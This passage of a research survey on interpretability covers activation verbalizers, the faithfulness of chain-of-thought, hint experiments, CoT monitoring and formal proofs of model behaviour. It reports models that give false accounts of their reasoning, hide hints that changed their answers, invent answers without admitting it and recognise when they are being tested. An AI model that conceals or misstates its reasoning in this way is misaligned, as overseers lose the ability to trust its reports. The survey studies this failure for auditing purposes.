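The description of the rabbit couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from descriptions and check them. They found that false claims like this one, called confabulations, were frequent and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training.

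Claims about the general theme were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but also named a source that wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving more weight to details that recur.

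*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) gives exact rates for four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. In another test, a language model that saw only the description had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

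| autoencoder for | claims unsupported or contradicted | share of the description they take up | correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three open models with Anthropic's recipe. In these, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, which seems to conflict with the flat rate that Anthropic found. Part of the difference may come from what each group measured:

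- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked claims that were verifiably false. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. If a text gives a singer's real name and the description adds that the passage comes from a music blog, this may be true, but it counts as unsupported.
- The rise with reconstruction has correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, but these use an index that averages the rate of bad claims with the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and repetition. Anthropic also found that writing quality declined during training, so the two groups agree on that part.

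Counted separately, bad claims did increase in the new autoencoders, by up to 11 percentage points depending on the measure, so the index doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The groups also used different models, texts and judges. Since both the FVE and the index tend to rise during training, a high correlation between them doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

None of these rates cover claims about what the model is doing internally, such as the claim that it plans to rhyme with "rabbit". Lek and colleagues excluded such claims because the source text can't confirm or refute them, and nobody knows how often they are false.

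### Why can a description be useful and mostly false?

Suppose the activations encode that a text is about a king of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but not which king. The verbalizer has learned to write specific descriptions, so it picks a name. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, and because the names are often wrong, it learns to treat any of them as "some Joseon king". A wrong name then works as well as the right one, and may give a better reconstruction than no name. A reader can still tell from the wrong name that the text is about Korean history, which is usually enough to pick the right continuation out of ten.

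Some of Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim increased it more if the claim was related to the text. These differences appeared only on average, so the reconstruction error is a poor way to tell which claims are true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this more directly on Anthropic's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the replacements made it noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the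 gist.

False words in a description can still carry information. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and sales, where the correct content of every description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. For instance, a verbalizer might write "Paris" whenever the story is set in Rome. A reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output relied on such wording far less, which suggests that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor had developed a private convention. Paraphrasing or translating a description wouldn't expose this convention, because "Paris" would still be there.

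Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule out such conventions. If a verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "cat" and the reconstructor swaps them back, the reconstructions don't change, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake every dog for a cat and every cat for a dog. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

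The proof shows what could happen, so Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from the descriptions that Anthropic's autoencoders write for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several rival versions with one or two claims changed. Another model, the judge, read the autoencoder's description and had to pick the true account. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than when it read the description of a different conversation, and 100% means it always picked correctly. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the right description, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

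Matching an account to the right conversation was much easier than telling true accounts from false ones, with matching scores of 58–74% for Qwen. Private conventions didn't explain the gap between the two tasks. An activation oracle was no better at telling true accounts from false ones, though Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text."

### Identifying a state without describing its role

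In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the problem is more basic than false details. They divide a description into an identifying part, which picks out the activations, and a characterizing part, which describes what the activations do in the model. In their example, a verbalizer might write that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words already lets the reconstructor rebuild the activations, the second claim adds nothing to the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would leave the score unchanged.

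Šekrst and Geld accept that words characterizing an internal state can affect the reconstruction. But training rewards words that bring the reconstruction closer to the original activations, whether or not those words are true. A false account of the state's role scores as well as a true one if both produce the same reconstruction.

Quoted text can help identify an activation without explaining it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Those tokens don't describe what the model does with the text, but the score is within the range that Anthropic reported for its own descriptions.

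The steering experiments are the main evidence against Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed Opus's answers, so the word seems to convey something true about what the activations do. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The researchers learned what the activations do separately, by changing them and watching the output. A word that led to the same region but described it wrongly would have received an equally high reconstruction score.

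This is a good reply regarding the score, and the two sides disagree less than one might expect, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also relied on independent checks in their case studies. The steering result is still evidence for the particular claim it tested, but how much it supports is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence of what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have reacted to the added activations as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the state influences the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief.

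Šekrst and Geld raise the same objection to one of the method's main uses, detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers read descriptions at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and marked the response if any description referred to a test. This happened on 26% of the problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified but in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way. The checks show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that the verbalizer's description of it as suspicion is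 correct.

Anthropic advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld consider this sound where a check exists, as with the Russian replies. Auditors most want the tool for finding hidden goals and deliberate deception, but in these cases a real model has no record of the truth to check against. Šekrst and Geld also criticise the announcement for claiming that the method turns Claude's "thoughts into text", a claim news outlets repeated, although Anthropic warns in the same announcement that descriptions can be wrong.

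They propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and testing the characterizing part by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This seems practical for a few important claims, though nobody has measured how many would pass. It would also have the same limits as the rabbit edit, which failed about half the time on a claim that was probably true.

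### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. When several lists of activations fit a description, the reconstructor's best single guess points towards their average. If μ is this average, the lowest possible loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖. For example, if the activations can point north, south, east or west with equal probability, the description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the lowest loss is 2 with or without the description, and training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including this information.

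The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations and has it remove the noise. If the verbalizer writes "east or west" and the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the reconstructor can conclude that the original pointed east. This rewards the verbalizer for useful information that doesn't change the average.

| model | bad claims, standard training | bad claims, Flow-NLA | writing defects, standard training | writing defects, Flow-NLA |
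|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Bad claims are claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, and writing defects are counted per description. The descriptions stayed about as useful for identifying properties of the text and choosing its continuation. They became slightly less useful for predicting whether two of the models would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly more useful for predicting this for the third.

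Most claims are still bad with Flow-NLA. The method mainly keeps the rate of bad claims near its level after the warm-up, so much of the confabulation must already be present by then. Changing the reward may not be enough to remove it.

Dingeto changed the model under study instead of the autoencoder. During training, simple classifiers are used to identify chosen content from the model's activations, and the model's weights are adjusted to make that content easier to identify. When Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M this way with 64 chosen words, the effect on its ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

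When a new verbalizer said a word was in the text, it was right 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A separate classifier that checked the verbalizer's claims against the activations ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary model. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, this figure was still 95% for the new verbalizer but fell to 51% for the ordinary model, about the same as guessing.

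This method gives an auditor a useful check, but only for content that someone chose before training. It had no advantage on other words. It can't be added to a finished model without further training, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in place. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and changing those activations barely affected the model's behaviour.

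Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to write out the original text from the activations at its last token. The model produced eight versions of each text. A program scored them by how well they answered questions about the original, and by how many names and numbers they got right. Preference optimization then trained the model to favour high-scoring versions over low-scoring ones. A separate language model answered new questions from the reconstructed text alone:

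| activations from | before preference optimization | after | best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.389 | 0.624 | 0.492 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.411 | 0.638 | 0.516 |

In these tests, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the text. Training it only on the high-scoring versions helped very little, so the comparison with worse versions was necessary.

On medical summaries, a version that used Llama to read its own activations invented patients' names in 10% of cases, while an activation oracle and two similar methods did so in 87–99%. The rate was already 6% before preference optimization, so that stage doesn't explain the low rate. The system gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly left names out. Its accuracy on patients' sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model with no information about the patient, and its output became more repetitive. Zhao and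 colleagues didn't compare the system with a natural language autoencoder. The system aims to recover the input text, which an auditor normally already has.

Bazzani and Mossing added a direct reward for accuracy, which Claude Opus 4.8 scored by comparing descriptions with the text and with samples of how the text might continue. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. One text mentioned an event for students of Korean, with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy wrote "likely university setting". When they used the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training, claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

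### Do the descriptions help with auditing?

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published tests that are closer to an auditor's work than reconstruction is. One test checks whether descriptions reveal things a model has picked up from a text but can't report when asked, such as when a book was written, how old a blog's author is or what an essay writer's native language is. Qwen3-8B usually guessed these better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this.

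In another test, Qwen had to look up a fact with a broken tool. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it made up an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the answer as invented. Only about 1% of descriptions suggested this when the model hadn't invented anything. The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the autoencoder was better at revealing invented answers.

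Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. These additions and the short period of accuracy training together improved most of their scores, but didn't help the verbalizer estimate a blogger's age or detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

More training with the standard reward didn't always help either. All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, descriptions became better at revealing secret words that some models had learned to hide, but worse at revealing when a book was written or what method the model had used on a maths problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. They suggest that descriptions may lose information that is of little use for reconstruction as they gain information that is more useful for it. If so, an auditor who picks the autoencoder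 with the highest FVE may get one whose descriptions leave out what the auditor needs to know.

The score for detecting misleading hints hardly changed after the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results point to a different explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In a similar task, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

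## Does a language model describe its own computation correctly?

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer without access to its activations. The model may explain itself after answering, when the explanation can no longer affect the answer, or it may write out its reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought (CoT). Reasoning written first can affect the answer because the model reads its own text as it produces each new token, so this reasoning may be part of the computation as well as a description of it.

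Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a description of its computation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The features they traced inside the model suggest a different method:

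1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. Another path found the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
3. Later features combined the results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last step is roughly "near 92 AND ends in 5", and no step carries a 1.

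As in the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues traced features in a substitute for the real model, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). To find out what each feature responds to, they recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" should respond to 16 + 29 but not to 16 + 28.

They also tested this feature with an intervention. It was active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. The model predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18.

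The intervention is good evidence that the model looks up the last digit. It is harder to be sure that the model never carries a 1, because the substitute may miss some paths.

Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. People usually explain addition in terms of carrying, so a model trained on their writing learns to produce the same explanation. Training also rewards correct sums, but it doesn't specify how the weights should produce them. While explaining, the model can use its earlier activations through its attention heads, but ordinary training does little to make it report what those activations did.

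Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers, like months arranged in a circle. The schoolbook explanation wouldn't describe this method either.

### Comparing explanations with activations

One arithmetic problem can't show how often explanations are wrong. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with their activations on many two-step questions. One asks for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The intermediate step is identifying the director, Ingmar Bergman, and the answer is Sweden.

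The model answered each question and then explained its answer. Another language model extracted the intermediate name from the explanation. Bhan and colleagues looked for this name in the activations at the last token of the film's title, using a method that has a model put activations into words. They counted the explanation as faithful if the name appeared in at least one layer they examined.

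When the answer was right, 48% of explanations from the smallest Gemma 2 model were faithful, compared with 69% from the largest. The largest model's explanations named the correct intermediate step, a person, for 78% of its right answers, but the researchers found that step in the activations for only 65%. So for at least 13% of right answers, the explanation named the correct person but the method did not detect that person in the activations.

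The model may have linked the film directly to Sweden and added Bergman afterwards, much as Claude added the carried 1. But the method may also have missed a name that was in the activations. Even when the method does find a name there, that name may not have influenced the answer.

Bhan and colleagues instead used a causal test on models classifying news and legal texts. They removed the direction for each concept in the model's explanation, such as "business", and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. When the model classified the text correctly, between 53% and 96% of the concepts passed, depending on the model and the type of text. Larger models weren't consistently better. On news, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 96%, and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 74%.

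### Reasoning written before the answer

A model can also write misleading steps before it answers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if this were a step towards 4, but Lindsey and colleagues found from its features that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5.

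When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model wrote different steps that led to the new answer. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model always found the correct root, whatever the user suggested, and that written step was faithful. The two pieces of reasoning may look equally careful to a reader, who can tell them apart only by examining the activations or changing the prompt.

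Most studies change the prompt, because this is much easier than tracing features. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing detail (the critical essay *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* summarises the design). For example, the positions of the correct answers might follow a pattern that suggested the next one. These details changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

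These were ordinary language models, which wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Newer reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mention such cues significantly more often. But they still omit many. In a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

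### What counts as using and mentioning a hint?

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models, most of them with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer. The models switched 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt.

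This definition is practical, but each model answered only once without the hint, so some switches may have happened by chance. It also misses hints that made a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

Young measured mentions of the hint in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

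| what the hint claimed | mentioned, according to Claude | mentioned, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| the model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
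| all five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap between the phrase search and the judge is largest for the professor's opinion. A model might note that a professor favours B, then give an unrelated argument as its reason for choosing B. The phrase search counts this as a mention, but a judge who asks whether the argument depends on the professor may not. The percentage of mentions is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to count them.

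With Claude as the judge, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap, so the higher score is weak evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

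Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final answers are usually short summaries and may leave out the hint for that reason.

The results were worse for medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini switched to the answer suggested by a misleading hint in the prompt in 72–82% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that leaves out the hint would not know that the hint had determined the answer.

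### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens in a transformer. They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning texts didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer, but many of these texts counted as faithful under other tests.

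One of these tests replaces the reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to it. For Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint, the answer changed for roughly 20–40% of the texts that didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. So the reasoning can help produce the answer even when a reader can't learn from it where the answer came from.

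They also had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 answers would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90%. They take the rise with more answers as a sign of incompleteness. However, if each answer had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and a user normally reads only one answer. With two less conversational hints, extra answers hardly raised the chance of a mention.

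Whether an omission matters depends on the claim being made. Suppose a model chose B but would have chosen C without a hint. If its explanation leaves out the hint, "I considered the symptoms" may be true but incomplete, while "I chose B because of the symptoms" is misleading.

### When the task requires written reasoning

A model can take an answer from a simple hint without writing anything down, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines hints that are harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths problems that were too hard for them, along with hints to the answers. One hint gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

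METR estimated how likely each model was to solve a clue without written reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the probability was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, researchers found only three in which the model might have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also copied three clues from Anthropic's earlier tests, and the models could solve all three without writing anything.

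METR's standard for faithfulness is looser than the one in most hint experiments. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the written reasoning includes the calculation steps, even though the model gives a false source for them. The models were unreliable, even with complex clues, under the stricter rule that they must mention the clue.

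A model's written reasoning may be enough for monitoring. METR had OpenAI's o3 read the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of those without. It also flagged about 99% of the runs with clues that needed no written reasoning. Answering a very hard problem without showing a proper solution is probably suspicious in itself, which would make this task easier than detecting a hidden motive.

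False alarms would be a problem if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every run it caught.

The experiment also relied on an unusual prompt, without which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made the models mention clues more often. The results held up under some attempts to make models hide their reasoning.

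The models in this test are also no longer current, and a stronger model may solve in its activations tasks for which these models needed written reasoning. METR's argument that planning sabotage would benefit from written reasoning therefore needs to be rechecked for each new model.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hint experiments stop being informative once a model learns to ignore the hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether a model's explanation helps predict its answers to similar questions. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without.

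Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information that other models lack.

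But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The score depends only on the model's answers, so we can't use it to tell whether the steps in an explanation are right. For example, Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 predicts correct sums whether or not Claude adds that way.

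### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, researchers can add training that does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- What activates a given feature?
- How does the output change if someone replaces an activation with one from another prompt?
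- How does the answer change if someone removes part of the prompt, such as a hint?

The correct answers came from existing labels and from running the interventions. On all three questions, a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it. The last question is especially relevant to hint experiments, because researchers can check the model's answer by removing the hint.

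To describe a feature, the model received the feature's direction in place of a word in its prompt, much like the separately trained verbalizers that describe activations. The researchers tested it on features that weren't in the training data and on whole lists of activations, which it had never learned to describe. A language model scored the feature descriptions by their similarity to existing labels. For the lists of activations, the table gives the simulation score used for feature labels, multiplied by 100.

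| source of the description of Llama 3.1 8B | features | whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Copying the label of the most similar training feature is a suitable baseline because it shows how far a model could get by memorising. The trained model clearly beat this baseline, and needed only 0.8% as much training data to match it. But on whole activations, the trained model did only modestly better than the untrained model's best attempt.

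The older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations and doesn't require a model to explain itself. Even when a model describes itself, the explaining model is a retrained copy and the model it describes stays unchanged, so the copy may be wrong about its own new computations.

Training a model to describe its features also teaches it to reproduce automatic labels, including their mistakes. Questions about interventions avoid this problem because the correct answer is whatever the model does after the change, but they cover only the changes that someone thinks to ask about.

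## How much of a model's behaviour does an explanation account for?

A formal explanation is a mathematical argument that derives a number from a model's weights, such as the share of all possible inputs that the model gets right. The explanation accounts for most of that behaviour if the derived number is close to the true one and takes little calculation to reach. If the number is well below the true one, part of the behaviour is still unexplained, even if every statement about the model is true.

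### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single attention head and no layers of neurons. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

They first worked out that each model's attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. When a number increases by 1, the attention it gets relative to the other numbers grows by a factor of about 3.4. On the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the head should therefore give roughly 77% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39.

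They then used this account to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The more operations the calculation takes, the longer the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this, including these:

| proof | what it checks | operations | guaranteed accuracy |
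|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| cubic | only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| sub-cubic | groups of such inputs, using the worst case in each | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 12, 40, 7, 39, it's enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 39 and 7, 40, 7, 39. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that the head largely ignores small numbers. It checks whether the model would be right even with the most harmful small number, rather than checking each one separately.

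The guarantee gets weaker because, for every part the explanation leaves out, a proof has to use the value that would lower accuracy most. An ordinary ablation might use the part's average activation instead.

Small unexplained errors can add up quickly under this rule. The models compute their attention scores by multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so replacing the whole product with it causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors don't combine this badly, but the researchers could only show this by multiplying out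 the matrices.

They also found that more faithful explanations give better guarantees. For the same kind of proof, the guarantee tended to be higher in models where the main pattern was more dominant, although even the clearest of these relationships was moderate (R² = 0.41). Their other main finding, that shorter proofs require more understanding, follows partly from the method, because a proof has to check whatever the explanation leaves open.

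*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. A higher guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. This is stricter than testing a sample of interventions, because the guarantee covers every input. However, a poor guarantee can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a way to bound its errors with little computation. Gross and colleagues also tested only one-layer models on a toy task.

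### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is too hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, the digits of π look random, so it is sensible to guess that 0 appears one time in ten, but nobody has been able to prove that each digit appears equally often.

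A heuristic explanation allows this kind of guess. It gives the best estimate on the assumption that the only structure is what someone has already pointed out, and the estimate changes if someone later points out more.

If each input to the formula (a AND b) AND (b AND c) is independently true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate that the whole formula is true 1/16 of the time. Accounting for the b they share raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

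Circuit researchers already reason this way. If an early curve detector excites a later one, they conclude that the first helps the second detect curves. To prove this, they would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the effect, but they normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

The Center also wrote a heuristic explanation for the models that pick the largest of several numbers. It roughly followed the cubic proof but estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the guarantees were. But unlike a guarantee, an estimate can be too high. This matters to an auditor because a hidden flaw is likely to be structure that nobody has pointed out.

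### Counting what remains surprising

The Center measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation's score is the sum of two parts, both measured in bits, and a lower total is better. The first part counts the details of the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how surprising the model's behaviour still is once we know those details. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0.

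The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each a tree of 7 AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each row of the table adds something to the explanation:

| what the explanation points out | surprise of the explanation | estimated chance of TRUE | remaining surprise | total |
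|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is OR | 1 | 0.75 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| the NOT gates follow a pattern | 1 + 15 = 16 | 0.78125 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 16 + 7 = 23 | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/1) = 0 | 23 |

**No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so each one adds 1 bit.

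Specifying that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four input combinations, so each TRUE output is now less surprising.

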